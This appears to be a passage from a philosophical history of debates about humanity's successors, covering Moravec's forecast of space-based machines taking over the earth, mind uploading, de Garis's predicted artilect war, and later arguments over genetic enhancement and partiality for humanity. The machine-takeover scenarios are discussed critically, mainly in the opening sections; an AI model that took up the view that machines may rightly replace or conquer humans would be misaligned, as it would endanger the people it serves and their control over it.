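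People normally choose to become parents, but humanity as a whole has not chosen to have machine children. Minsky asked how many mind-children people should produce, what these children should know and who should decide their attributes, but he left these questions open. When Platt asked about the rights of people who didn't love progress, Moravec said they would get used to it and ought to enjoy it, since wealth would be astronomical. But people may get used to a change they were entitled to object to, such as being rehoused in another town because the state flooded their valley for a reservoir.

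Moravec also told Platt that nobody would be forced. People would choose to buy a housecleaning robot, then one that learns, then one that claims to be conscious. But moments earlier he had said that progress, like evolution, is "inflicted on people". His forecast fits that remark better. A family that buys a cleaning robot consents to having it in their home, but the danger in his forecast comes from an abandoned research station in space and would also threaten families who never bought a robot.

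Children also don't usually take their parents' place by force. Parents grow old and die whether or not they have children, and the children take over gradually. Minsky noted, though, that evolution may favour offspring that do not have to compete with living parents. One species of octopus starves itself to death after spawning. This may help explain why parents die, but it doesn't entitle children to hasten their deaths.

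Moravec expected the machines in space to eventually want the earth for their own purposes. He told Platt that humanity would not last long after that, but "the takeover will be swift and painless". Such a takeover would be *Conquest* even if it were painless, just as a daughter who painlessly killed her father to get his house would still be a murderer. Moravec also hoped the machines would later reconstruct everyone in a simulation. Even if the simulated people were the originals, the machines would have had no right to kill them.

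*Childless Succession* fits the comparison better, because the humans in it die of old age and nobody takes anything from them. But human parents may accept dying partly because the human race continues through their children, and it does not continue if the children are machines.

### Other people's children

Moravec and Minsky chose to work on intelligent machines, expected to share values with them and were willing to be replaced. Even if all these doubts were answered for them, other people might still object. Not being asked for permission isn't a sufficient reason, since a couple don't need their neighbours' consent to have a baby, even though the baby may one day compete with the neighbours' children for jobs. But the neighbours could object if the couple knew their child had a substantial chance of killing everyone in the street.

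Parents can also bequeath only what they own. A couple can leave their daughter their own house, but not the house next door. Similarly, Moravec could welcome machines as his heirs and leave them everything he owned, but he couldn't leave them the earth, because it didn't belong to him.

Comparing machines to children also implies duties for their makers, which Moravec did not always accept. In his 1994 forecast, taxes on automated companies pay everyone a pension from birth, and humans protect this income by keeping the vote for themselves. He expected people to have few qualms about keeping even very superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage", since they could build the machines to enjoy it. But parents who raised a child to enjoy serving them, and made sure she could never vote, would be treating her badly. The plan therefore wrongs the machines if they are humanity's children, and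 if they are instead tools that nobody can wrong, humans have no parental reason to step aside for them.

### Moving human minds into machines

Moravec described successors descended from human culture, but he also thought that humans could gradually become machines themselves. *No Loyalty to DNA*, Brad Leithauser's (1989) review of *Mind Children*, quotes Moravec's account of how this might work. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient and writes a program that simulates a thin layer of brain tissue. The patient can press a button that lets the program temporarily take over from the tissue. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue and moves on to the next layer. Eventually the skull is empty and the mind is running on a computer. In a gentler version, a computer monitors the traffic between the two halves of the brain,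 learns to imitate it and takes over lost functions as the brain ages.

Mind transfer avoids some of the objections to machine descendants. The successors would have been born to human parents and remember human childhoods, so someone attached to humanity would have more reason to care about them. Each patient would consent and could stop between layers. People who feared being left behind could keep up by making the same change.

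Whether the patient survives is less clear. If the program sends the same signals as the tissue did, the patient will report no difference, even if the procedure is slowly destroying the patient's consciousness. Moravec thought that a person is a pattern, so anything with the right pattern would be that person. But a surgeon could copy the pattern twice. Moravec imagined that one copy of a person might emigrate to space while another stayed on earth, "psychologically modified to prefer staying".

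A person might also survive the transfer but then change too much to remain the same person. Vinge thought that a mind with the same capacity for thousands of years would come to resemble a repeating tape loop. To live indefinitely it would have to grow, and he wondered what fellow-feeling it could then have with the soul it had originally been. Minsky similarly told Horgan that he would love to know how the cellist Yo-Yo Ma feels when playing, but thought he could find out only by becoming Yo-Yo Ma, and then he would no longer be Minsky.

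Leithauser's doubt concerns humanity more than individuals. He suggests that mortality may shape human life so deeply that deathless people would not be human, and their arrival would be a kind of extinction. He also thinks that much of the art people now revere would lose its force, because appreciating it depends on a shared helplessness before death. It would be odd to call this extinction a harm to people who had happily chosen it, but others could regret it, much as a few elderly speakers might mourn a language that everyone else had willingly given up.

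People who refuse the transfer have more practical complaints. Moravec saw that transformed humans might trample the planet, so he proposed that anyone who wanted to exceed broad human limits give up their legal standing as a human, their vote and their right to live on earth. In return they would get enough money for a home in space and complete freedom there. This is a serious attempt to protect unenhanced humans, since it puts the burdens of the change on the people who choose it.

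But Moravec did not expect the protection to last. He wrote that being eaten by more advanced beings might be routine for humans who "dally too long on slow Earth" before converting. So people who wanted to stay human would eventually have to choose between giving up their humanity and dying. Agreeing under such a threat would hardly count as consent. They may be wise to convert, but they would still have a complaint against whoever created the threat.

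Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be safer than building machines from scratch, but he could not promise this. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplification would create a "rather sinister elite", and Vinge observed that humans evolved to treat competition as deadly. A machine without that history might be kinder, in which case people attached to humanity might be safer with successors that had never been human.

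The best outcome Vinge could imagine was that humans would become their own successors and treat those who stayed unaltered benignly. The successors might even make these people appear to be the masters of godlike slaves. Like the inhabitants of Bernal's zoo, the unaltered people would then be comfortable but deceived about who was in charge.

### Cosmists and Terrans

The computer scientist Hugo de Garis expected people who objected to successors to form a political movement. In May 1989, he wrote *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), arguing that building "artilects", artificial intellects far beyond human ability, would become the primary global political issue of the twenty-first century. By August 1997, he had named the two sides. Hal Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, described a *Wired* interview in which de Garis called those who favoured building artilects Cosmists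 and those who opposed it Terrans. De Garis later developed these ideas in his best-known statement of them, the book *The Artilect War* (2005).

In a passage quoted in the 1999 online posting *Artilects & stuff*, de Garis calls it "almost inevitable" that this disagreement will lead to a war that kills billions of people before the end of the twenty-first century. In *The Coming Artilect War*, an essay that a blog reposted in 2012, he writes that the Cosmists would see themselves in quasi-religious terms as builders of gods. The Terrans would fear that advanced artilects might decide to wipe humans out. To eliminate this risk, they would insist that nobody ever build artilects, and they would be prepared to go to war over it. He also describes Cyborgists, who want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains. De Garis expressed mixed feelings in public but called himself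 a Cosmist in private.

The Terrans' complaint against the makers is about harm. Demanding zero risk would be asking too much, since people impose small risks of death on one another whenever they drive. But the Terrans can legitimately object if a minority exposes everyone else to a substantial risk of extinction, even if extinction is far from certain. The Cosmists' religious feeling doesn't answer this objection, because people may take great risks with their own lives for their faith, but not with the lives of people who don't share it.

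It doesn't follow that the Terrans could legitimately fight the war de Garis predicted. People may use force to defend themselves against a serious threat, but most of the billions killed would probably have had no part in building the machines. To justify so many deaths, the Terrans would at least have to show that extinction was likely and that nothing less destructive could prevent it. Inspections, treaties or sabotage of the laboratories might prevent it with far fewer deaths.

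De Garis's two parties also leave out people whose objection depends on how artilects are built. James Veverka (1999) repeated a question from a reader called Spike in a reply to the *Artilects & stuff* posting. Spike believed that artilects were extremely dangerous but that nobody could stop them indefinitely, so responsible and ethical people should develop them carefully. Spike asked which team someone with this view should join.

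## 1997 to 2006: the dispute over genetic enhancement and human dignity

De Garis expected humanity to divide over machines, and in 1997 he named the two parties. That same year, scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep called Dolly, and genetically engineered children began to seem nearer than godlike machines. Much of the argument about successors over the next decade concerned such children.

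### GenRich and Naturals

Lee Silver, a molecular biologist at Princeton, made the best-known forecast in his book *Remaking Eden* (1997). Times Higher Education's *It's not the meek who will inherit* presents it as a scene set in the United States on 15 May 2350, when everyone belongs to one of two classes, the "GenRich" or the "Naturals". According to Prospect's *Two tiers for the future*, the GenRich make up a tenth of the population and all carry synthetic genes. The classes cut across the old racial lines. The Naturals get little education and cannot breed successfully with the GenRich.

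In Silver's scenario, nobody plans this split. George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi (2002) report in *Protecting the Endangered Human* that Silver expects parents to seek genetic advantages for their children much as they now seek early schooling, and that he thinks the market will make the technology unstoppable. According to Beliefnet's *The Dawn of a Second Human Species* (2000), he expects the technology to stay expensive for the foreseeable future. Rich families would keep buying advantages that poor families could not afford, and after a few centuries the division between rich and poor might become hereditary.

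The forecast's weakest assumption is that genetic enhancement will stay expensive. Many medical technologies have become cheap, and a government could pay for enhancement as it pays for vaccines. But the newest genes might always be expensive, and poor families would then get them a generation after rich families did.

Silver describes an extreme version of *Divided Humanity*, but each couple in it does only what most parents do, so it is hard to say who, if anyone, has wronged the Naturals.

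### A treaty to protect the species

Annas and colleagues, who specialise in law and medicine, thought the Naturals had more to fear than competition. They argued as follows.

1. Cloning will lead to attempts to create "better" children.
2. If the attempts succeed, a new species or subspecies will emerge.
3. Its members will probably see ordinary humans as inferior and "fit for slavery or slaughter", and ordinary humans may strike first to protect themselves.
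4. Species-altering experiments are therefore potential weapons of mass destruction, and every country should outlaw them.

They drafted a "Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species". States that joined would have to take all reasonable action, including passing criminal laws, to stop anyone from starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo, or with embryos, eggs or sperm intentionally altered in a way that descendants would inherit. The draft makes no exception for preventing disease. It would not ban drugs, brain implants or genetic changes that stay within one person's body, so it would allow the surgery that Bernal and Moravec imagined.

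Annas and colleagues thought species-altering experiments would wrong several parties. Unenhanced humans might lose their lives or their freedom. The altered children would be subjects of dangerous experiments, and other people might deny them equal rights. A scientist or corporation that redesigned humanity would also wrong humanity as a whole, by making a decision it had no moral authority to make. Annas and colleagues wanted a body representing everyone on the planet to make such decisions, and they saw the United Nations as the only existing candidate.

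The claim about humanity depends on what counts as altering the species. *Human Enhancement Ethics* (Bostrom and Savulescu, 2008) summarises a reply by the philosopher Eric Juengst, who points out that a species changes with every birth and death. Taken literally, a ban on altering it would require everyone to reproduce by cloning, which the treaty forbids. If only changes to humanity's defining traits count, most inheritable modifications would be allowed. The treaty's articles avoid this problem by banning specific procedures whatever their effects. But the ban then covers far more than the reason for it justifies, because it also stops a couple from removing a gene for a fatal disease from their embryo, which would not redesign humanity.

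The prediction of violence is more serious. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) argues that societies always run some risk that one group will enslave or kill another, and that they have laws and institutions to prevent this, which work even though citizens differ greatly in strength and intelligence. The tallest ninety per cent of the population, for example, could in principle gang up on the shortest tenth, but they don't. Bostrom also expects a continuum of people with different modifications, overlapping with the unmodified, instead of two separate camps.

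But tall people have little to gain from such a war, they have short friends and children, and they are not strong enough to overpower the police. The analogy is therefore reassuring about modest enhancements but not about radical ones. Bostrom makes an exception for beings so capable that one of them, or a small group, could take over the planet. He argues that anyone creating such a being would have to ensure that it had humane inclinations, and that the programmer of a superintelligence should have to make a strong case that launching it was safer than not doing so. He regarded this scenario as science fiction at the time, but thought it might remain so for only a few decades.

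Part of the predicted violence also comes from the unenhanced. If they massacred enhanced people who had done nothing, the danger of such a massacre could hardly be a complaint against its victims.

The United Nations struggled to agree even on a much narrower measure, a French and German proposal for a treaty against human cloning. The Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003) describes how the UN voted 80 to 79 in November 2003 to suspend work on the proposal.

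### Fukuyama on equal rights

Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist and member of the US President's Council on Bioethics, worried more about the end of equality than about slaughter. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he wanted to steer technology towards therapy and away from redesigning the species. He held that all humans share an essential quality, "Factor X", that gives them a higher moral status than the rest of nature. According to The Christian Century, Factor X consists of reason, moral choice, language and a broad range of emotions.

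Fukuyama (2004), in *Transhumanism*, gives the political argument in its shortest form. Transhumanists are people who want enhancement to be widely available.

1. People have equal rights because they share a human essence that matters more than differences in skin colour, beauty or even intelligence.
2. Transhumanists want to modify that essence.
3. If some people modify it and others do not, equal rights lose their foundation.

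Fukuyama recalls that the American Declaration of Independence called all men equal in 1776 but left out women and black people. Advanced societies, he says, learned slowly and painfully that simply being human entitles a person to legal and political equality. He fears that enhanced people would claim superior rights, and asks what rights would remain for those left behind, especially in countries too poor to afford the technology. So he thinks enhancement would mainly wrong the unenhanced, although every citizen has an interest in living under equal laws.

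In *Transhumanism: The World's Most Dangerous Idea?*, Bostrom (2004) replies that enhanced and unenhanced people could be equal under the law whether "essence" is defined narrowly or broadly. If it means something narrow, such as a human genome, equal rights don't depend on it. A visitor from space with consciousness and moral agency would deserve moral standing without it, and denying her that standing would resemble discrimination by race or sex. If it means something broad, such as the capacity for moral agency, better memory and longer life would not remove it.

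This refutes the claim that enhancement must destroy the basis of equality. But Fukuyama could still worry about what people will believe. A rule that protects every human is easy to apply because nobody has to pass a test. If the law instead protected everyone capable of moral agency, somebody could set a test for it, and newborn babies would fail. One solution is for the law to protect all humans and also any other being with moral agency. The unenhanced would then lose no legal protection when others became enhanced.

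Fukuyama's other argument is that enhancement could have unintended effects, because humans' good traits are tied to their bad ones. He thinks people who never felt jealousy would never feel love either. This is a good reason for caution about altering emotions, but it applies less clearly to improving memory, since it is less obvious that any virtue depends on having a poor one.

His line between therapy and redesign is also hard to draw. Bostrom and Roache's *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement* (2008) describes a brilliant woman with a brain disease that lowers her abilities but leaves them above average. Curing her would be therapy, even though it would raise her further above the average. Bringing a healthy but slow person closer to the average would be enhancement. If a health service could treat only one of them, it isn't clear why it should choose her.

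### Dignity as a status and as a quality

Many opponents of enhancement said it threatened human dignity. Bostrom distinguishes two things they might mean. Dignity as a status is the inalienable right to a basic level of respect, while dignity as a quality is worthiness or excellence, which people have to very different degrees. A swindler in prison has the same status as the nurse whose savings he stole, but is much less worthy or excellent.

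Bostrom argues that both humans and posthumans (radically enhanced successors) can have dignity in both senses. He thinks Fukuyama treats moral recognition as a fixed supply, so that giving any to posthumans would mean taking it from babies, disabled people or the unenhanced. But Western societies have extended full status to men without property, to women and to non-white people, and did not have to take it from anyone else. On his view, dignity depends on what a being is and could become, not on its ancestry.

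So the unenhanced would be entitled to the same basic respect as before, but they might not get it. When earlier societies extended this respect to new groups, the people who already had it were usually more powerful than the newcomers and could decide whether to include them. Successors might be stronger than humans from the start, so the humans in *Surpassed* would still depend on their goodwill.

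The bioethicist Leon Kass was more concerned with dignity as a quality, and feared that enhancement would degrade the people who underwent it. He wrote that turning a man into a cockroach would dehumanise him, and that trying to make him more than a man might do so too. Kass expected technical mastery of human nature to end in a society like the one in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, with man reduced to "a contented cow".

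Bostrom answers that nature also gives us cancer, dementia and a disposition to murder, so being natural doesn't make a trait good. He also points out that the rulers in *Brave New World* deliberately stunt most citizens and train them not to want independence, so the citizens are not enhanced. Enhancement could instead make people braver or kinder than anyone is now. Some people would no doubt make degrading choices, as some do already, but Bostrom would respond with education and persuasion, not a ban. He notes that modern humans might seem posthuman to a hunter-gatherer, yet living in cities and reading books has not made them worthless.

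### Habermas and the designed child

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected on behalf of people designed by their parents. In a passage from *The Future of Human Nature* (2003) that Bostrom quotes, he warns that people who know their traits were programmed may feel less free to choose their own lives. He fears this knowledge could also undermine "the essentially symmetrical relations between free and equal human beings".

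Upbringing also shapes children without their consent, but Habermas thought they could still challenge it. A daughter whose parents made her practise the violin can argue with them, give it up and later decide their ambition was foolish. If they had chosen genes to make her musical, she could not undo that choice, and she could never choose their genes. The philosopher Hans Jonas had earlier called this kind of power "the future bondage of the living to the dead".

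Bostrom replies that the daughter has as many choices as she would have had if chance had selected her genes. She may well have more, because health, intelligence and self-control are useful in most lives. He adds that future people would have better technology and could undo changes they disliked. In the 1970s, critics wrongly predicted that children conceived by in vitro fertilisation would suffer severe psychological damage once they learned of their origins. If playing Mozart to pregnant women made their children more musical, nobody would ban it for fear that a child might one day feel programmed.

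These are good answers to the worry about lost choices, but they don't fully answer the worry about equality, which concerns how the daughter stands towards her parents. If a manager assigns a man to the night shift, he can ask the manager to justify the decision, whereas he would have nobody to ask if a lottery had assigned him the same hours. Designed children could likewise demand that their parents justify the design.

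Parents could often justify a genetic choice to their child. A daughter could hardly resent resistance to malaria, and Habermas allowed parents to prevent serious disease, since they can presume that the child would consent. But she would have a strong complaint if they gave her the lungs and shoulders of a champion swimmer because they wanted a medal in the family, and these made her unsuited to anything else. Habermas's objection therefore supports limits on what parents may choose, but not a ban on every choice.

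The unenhanced cannot raise this objection on their own behalf. In Silver's forecast, it would apply to everyone except the Naturals. It also would not apply to adults who enhanced themselves.

### Goods that people cannot imagine

Another argument for enhancement appeals to benefits that nobody can yet describe. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom observes that chimpanzees lack the mental capacity to understand human ambitions, philosophy or relationships. He suggests that humans may be equally unable to grasp what a radically enhanced life would offer. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to raise its intelligence to the modern human level. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or humour. Bostrom and Ord conclude that uncertainty about the results of enhancement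 is a strong consideration in its favour.

Like the thinking plant in *Erewhon*, the tribe shows that benefits can exist without being imaginable beforehand. But the tribe could not have imagined nuclear weapons either. Bostrom and Ord accept that bad surprises are possible, and argue that uncertainty is a reason to leave things alone only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains. Since nobody can estimate the value of something unimaginable, most of the case for enhancement has to rest on benefits people can foresee, such as the cures for diseases and protection against pandemics that Bostrom and Ord list.

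Even if the unimaginable goods are real, people may decline them for themselves. A man deaf from birth may not be able to imagine what music is like. If he refuses an operation that would let him hear, his friends can tell him that he may be giving up something wonderful, but he is entitled to refuse whether or not he appreciates what he is missing. He may also reasonably think that his life already contains enough, or that the operation would change him too much. Bostrom and Ord reply to this last concern that children change profoundly as they grow up and nobody thinks this bad for them.

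The man would be in a weaker position if he sat on a committee deciding whether anyone could have the operation, because his own inability to imagine music would be a poor reason to keep it from others who want to hear. The comparison is therefore more effective against people who want to ban enhancement than against people who merely decline it. It works least well as a reason for humans to give way to successors who would keep the new goods for themselves, since humans would gain no more from those goods than chimpanzees gain from opera.

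### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord suspected that much opposition to enhancement came from status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is the existing one. Psychologists have found signs of this bias in many settings. Researchers in California asked electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of those who had reliable service, 60.2 per cent preferred to keep it, and 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Of the customers with the less reliable service, 58.3 per cent preferred to keep it, and 5.8 per cent chose the reliable service.

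Bostrom and Ord propose the "reversal test" to detect the same bias in judgements about enhancement. Applied to intelligence, it works as follows.

1. A critic thinks that a small, safe rise in everyone's intelligence would have bad consequences overall.
2. The critic then considers a small fall. Almost everyone who rejects the rise will reject the fall too.
3. The critic is therefore committed to thinking that the present level is better than the levels just above and just below it.
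4. Out of all the levels that human intelligence might have had, very few are likely to be best in this way, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present level were one of them.
5. The critic must therefore explain why the present level is so good. Without an explanation, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

The test challenges specific objections to enhancement. Some critics feared that more intelligent people would invent deadlier weapons. If that danger outweighs the benefits of intelligence, making everyone slightly less intelligent should improve the world. Others said that raising everyone's intelligence would benefit nobody, since no one would gain an advantage over others. By the same reasoning, lowering everyone's intelligence by putting a little lead in the water supply would harm nobody.

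Evolution has not necessarily found the best level of intelligence for people today, although a critic might say it has. Larger brains use more energy and babies' heads have to fit through the birth canal, but food is now plentiful in much of the world and surgeons can perform caesareans. Evolution also favours traits that help genes spread, whether or not they make people's lives go well.

Another possible explanation is transition costs, which can outweigh the benefits of moving to a better state. The United States might be better off with metric units but still have good reason not to switch. Bostrom and Ord give the example of making everyone four inches taller, which would bring no obvious benefit and make existing clothes and doorways too small. They think the costs of higher intelligence, such as rewriting school curricula, would be small compared with its permanent benefits.

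To check that judgement, they add a second test. Suppose poison in the water supply is about to cause everyone mild brain damage, and scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to compensate. Surely people should take it. Years later the poison begins to disappear, so everyone will gradually become more intelligent than they were before the poisoning. It would be absurd to add new poison to prevent this. If it is good to let intelligence rise in this case, it seems good to raise it where there was never any poison, since the result would be much the same.

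### Limits of the test

Bostrom and Ord's tests make it hard to believe that a small, safe and universal rise in intelligence would be bad overall, but they are less useful for judging successors to humans.

One limit of the test is that it is less conclusive for very large changes, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote. Let G(x) be how good the consequences are when average intelligence is x. If a rise and a fall of size e would both make things worse, G(x + e) and G(x − e) are both lower than G(x). Assuming that G changes smoothly, it then has a peak somewhere between x − e and x + e. If e is one point on today's IQ scale, the peak has to lie within a window two points wide, which would be a coincidence. If e is a hundred points, the window is two hundred points wide, and a peak within it would be no surprise.

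"The Reversal Test" partly answers this by imagining a long series of poisonings, each followed by the therapy and then by recovery, until intelligence is far above today's level. It asks at which point people should have refused the therapy or kept the poison. It is hard to name one, but that doesn't show that the whole series is harmless, since a man who moves his bed an inch closer to a cliff each night may also be unable to say which move was the mistake.

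Bostrom and Ord would answer the objection that only the rich could afford enhancement by asking whether the world would be better if the rich suffered slight brain damage. Most people would say no, which suggests that inequality alone does not make the enhancement bad overall. But Bostrom and Ord admit that this reasoning does not work for someone of average welfare. That person's present level of ability is the best one as far as equality is concerned, because raising or lowering it would make society less equal.

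Some critics can accept the test and pass it. The philosopher Michael Sandel opposes genetic enhancement because he thinks parents should be open to children whose traits they did not choose. He also seems to think that parents already control their children too much, so he would welcome a change towards less control. Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord overlooked another way to meet the burden of proof, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they thought.

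People may also prefer what they have because they are attached to it. Philosophers examined this reason more closely in the following years. Bostrom and Ord mention an experiment in which students were randomly given a mug or a chocolate bar, and about nine in ten kept the gift they had received. They concede that the students may have grown fond of their gifts, which need not be irrational, but insist that an ethical judgement should do more than reflect what someone happens to like.

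The most important limit of both tests is that they concern only whether the consequences would be good overall. Bostrom and Ord leave open whether some moral constraints hold even when breaking them would bring better results. One candidate is the rule that doctors may not treat competent patients against their will.

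## 2006 to 2016: whether being human is a reason to side with humans

Bostrom and Ord had not accepted attachment as a sufficient basis for ethical judgement. Over the next ten years, several philosophers asked whether it might be a good reason in its own right. If it is, unenhanced humans could object to losing humanity simply because it is theirs, without having to show that humans are better than their successors.

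### Williams and the point of view of the universe

The best-known defence of this idea is Bernard Williams's *The Human Prejudice* (2006), an essay published three years after the English philosopher's death. Williams begins with the old belief that humans have a definite importance in the universe. Renaissance writers mostly thought this importance was great, while Bertrand Russell, dwelling on the vastness of space, wrote as if it were tiny. Williams thinks both views depend on an illusion.

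1. The universe has no point of view, so nothing is important or unimportant from it.
2. Things can still be important to someone, and humans are important to humans.
3. People who treat "it's a human being" as a reason are expressing this importance. They are not claiming that humans rank above other animals in some absolute sense.
4. Any further reason they gave, such as humans' use of language, would also be something that matters to humans. The preference for humans therefore neither has nor needs independent support.

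In Williams's example, people who hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building send all the help they can, for that reason alone. Peter Singer, the philosopher who did most to popularise the term "speciesism", would have them instead check each individual for the properties that make someone a person, such as awareness of oneself over time. Williams asks why these properties should count if being human does not. If they count because humans value them, then being human counts too, since humans also value humanity. If they count because a world with more self-awareness is better, the argument again relies on the point of view of the universe.

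*Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of university teaching notes, replies that someone who judges that humans are no more important than other animals is also judging from a human point of view, and doesn't need a cosmic one. This seems right, and it means the first step of Williams's argument favours neither side. That leaves his claim that loyalty to humans is a value people already have. But people have given up other loyalties after thinking about them, and Singer believes they should give up this one.

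### The comparison with racism

Singer, in *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, restates his view that bias in favour of one's own species is in important respects parallel to the biases behind racism and sexism. Williams thought the preference for humans had a different structure. Racists seldom offered race itself as a reason, and when they had to defend themselves they made false claims about intelligence or character. People who favour humans openly give being human as their reason and don't rely on anything else to support it.

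The bioethicist Julian Savulescu replied in a 2009 chapter that this difference is an accident of history. Christopher Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, reports the reply and defends Williams against it. A racist could drop the false claims and say that he favours white people simply because they are white. He would be more candid but still racist, so Savulescu is right that the difference in structure can't show that favouring humans isn't a prejudice. Williams himself had conceded that it might be one.

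Savulescu also argued that species membership is too arbitrary to matter, since it depends on chromosomes or on who can breed with whom. He imagined people discovering that half the human population was made of silicon instead of carbon. Few would stop caring about a silicon husband or neighbour. Grau answers that Williams used the everyday idea of a human being, which is much older than genetics and would include the silicon neighbours. This defends Williams well but weakens his argument against some successors. If people can be human in the relevant sense without human chromosomes, artificial minds that grew up in human families might one day qualify.

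This dispute rests on a disagreement about where reasons come from. Savulescu holds that the badness of pain gives everyone a reason to relieve it, whatever they care about. Williams held that a person has a reason only if sound deliberation could lead to it from something that already motivates them. Savulescu objected that, on this view, parents who did not care about their children would have no reason to care about them. Grau replies that such parents might come to care through reflection and imagination. He adds that if some reasons don't depend on what people care about, a reason to care about humanity could be among them. So even if Savulescu is right about where reasons come from, that would not settle whether being human matters.

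Williams had a better ground for distinguishing speciesism from racism. A white man who thinks the only question is how "we" should treat black people is already prejudiced, because black people can also ask how they should treat him. With other animals, Williams says, how we should treat them is the only question there could be, because no animal can argue back or ask for a justification. But successors could do both, so humans could not rely on this ground to justify siding with their own species against them.

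### The managerial aliens

Williams saw that beings who could argue back would raise a new problem, and he explored it with a story about benevolent, reasonable aliens who are much better than humans at running peaceful societies. The aliens have found that too much attachment to one's own species or culture causes instability, so they propose to painlessly rid humans of their prejudices and some of their cultural peculiarities.

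Williams expects humans to divide into collaborators and resisters. The resisters' slogan might be "Defend humanity", which he compares to the appeal of an ethnic group that wants to avoid assimilation. He then supposes that the aliens reach a harsher judgement, that human prejudices are incurable and this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. The collaborators have already agreed to set aside their attachment to their own kind, so if they now hesitate, their hesitation may be one more prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

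Singer answered that he would be on "the side that does what is right". He thought it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge would decide to remove humanity. But he would accept removal if it were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery. Savulescu thought self-interest could justify resisting, though he also wrote that people might have reason to create vastly superior lives instead of continuing the human line. Grau complained that, on this view, humans can defend themselves only by setting morality aside.

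Humans could defend themselves morally without appealing to species loyalty. They are persons, and even an impartial observer from a third planet could tell the aliens that killing them would be wrong. Their complaint would be the same as that of the children whom T. H. Huxley's administrator gets rid of for the good of his colony. The aliens would also need humans' consent to treat them for prejudice. The story is therefore a problem for people who, like Singer, judge acts by their consequences, but not for everyone who thinks species is irrelevant.

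Loyalty to humanity matters more when nobody's rights are at stake. Suppose the aliens only offer pleasant classes, and over two centuries people freely give up their languages and festivals, and finally stop having children. Nobody has been killed or coerced, so anyone who resists has to object that something they love is disappearing.

That appeal might move other humans, but not the aliens, who could be just as loyal to their own kind. It is therefore better suited to the people who make successors. It makes sense to ask an engineer who is building minds to replace humanity which side she is on, but the minds she builds could truthfully answer that they are on their own side. Williams allowed that two kinds of being might share moral principles and still be unable to live together, in which case their best option might be a non-aggression pact and coexistence at a distance.

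### Who is in the burning building?

*Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2016) alters Williams's burning building case to find out what makes people want to help. In one version, the people trapped inside are permanently unconscious. Pugh and colleagues think it far less plausible that rescuers should then mobilise every resource they can, although some effort might still be appropriate. They infer that people wanted to help in the original case because those inside were persons, not because they were human.

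This inference is too quick. Permanently unconscious people would not suffer in the fire and would gain little from a rescue, so the case changes how much they would benefit from help as well as whether they are persons. A nursery of newborn babies would be a better test. Babies lack the self-awareness that Singer requires of a person, yet rescuers would do everything they could. Critics might say this is because the babies will become persons, but Singer doesn't think potential counts. The nursery case suggests that Williams at least described correctly how people respond.

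In another version, which Pugh and colleagues call Case One, a permanently unconscious human is in one room, a benevolent alien with all the capacities of a person is in another, and a rescuer has time to save only one. They think the rescuer must save the alien because she matters for her own sake, not out of loyalty to a club of persons that includes them both. This is a convincing case against always putting humans first, but it has the same flaw as the previous case, since only the alien has much to lose.

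In Case Two, a human person is in one room and the alien is in the other. Pugh and colleagues find it plausible that the rescuer may save the human. Neither victim has capacities that the other lacks, so any reason to prefer the human must come from the human's relation to the rescuer. It would be a reason of partiality, like the one that permits a man to save his drowning brother instead of two strangers.

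But if two people have equal claims and only one can survive, perhaps the rescuer may save either, or should toss a coin. Being allowed to save the human therefore doesn't show that his being human is a reason to save him. A harder case has one human in the first room and two aliens in the second. Most people would let the rescuer save the human if he were her brother, but if he were a stranger, his being human would seem a poor excuse for letting two others die. Partiality for humanity, if it exists, is much weaker than partiality for family.

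Partiality towards humans also has to differ from favouring one's own race. Nobody would excuse a man who let two people drown so that he could save a third because the third was white. Pugh and colleagues therefore look for a valuable relationship that all humans share. They suggest a common history, in which only humans have taken part and through which humans developed the capacities that distinguish them from other animals. They don't regard the case as proven, and they note that two leading philosophers of partiality, John Cottingham and Samuel Scheffler, doubt that partiality can extend to humanity as a whole.

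A shared history gives people some reason to care about strangers, as when emigrants from the same village meet abroad. But it can't be enough on its own, because racists also appeal to shared history. The relationship must be worth valuing, and valuing it must be compatible with what people owe to outsiders. Pugh and colleagues accept a limit of this kind, holding that reasons of partiality apply only after people have met their more stringent duties to all persons. They cite the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who doubts that species membership matters but thinks that, if it did, it would justify doing only "marginally more" for humans.

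### Cohen on keeping what exists

Williams wanted people to stand by humans. In *Rescuing conservatism*, the socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a broader bias towards keeping existing things of value, even when something more valuable could replace them. He rejects the view that a valuable thing matters only for the amount of value it holds, which implies that people should replace it whenever they can get something more valuable.

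Cohen describes two ways of valuing a thing for more than the value it contains, and Pugh and colleagues illustrate both. In particular valuing, someone values a thing that is valuable in itself as the particular thing it is. Suppose builders could put up an even grander Great Pyramid, but only by demolishing the original. Someone who values the original in this way has a reason to refuse. Personal valuing depends on a person's special relation to the thing. A family might keep a shabby dining table that would be worth little to anyone else because a dead grandfather built it or because they remember arguing around it.

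Cohen applied both ideas to humans. One reason to preserve them is that they are creatures with a certain kind of value, and another is "that they are us". He would not even want genetic manipulation to remove all of humanity's bad features, such as envy, because those features are part of the package that people cherish.

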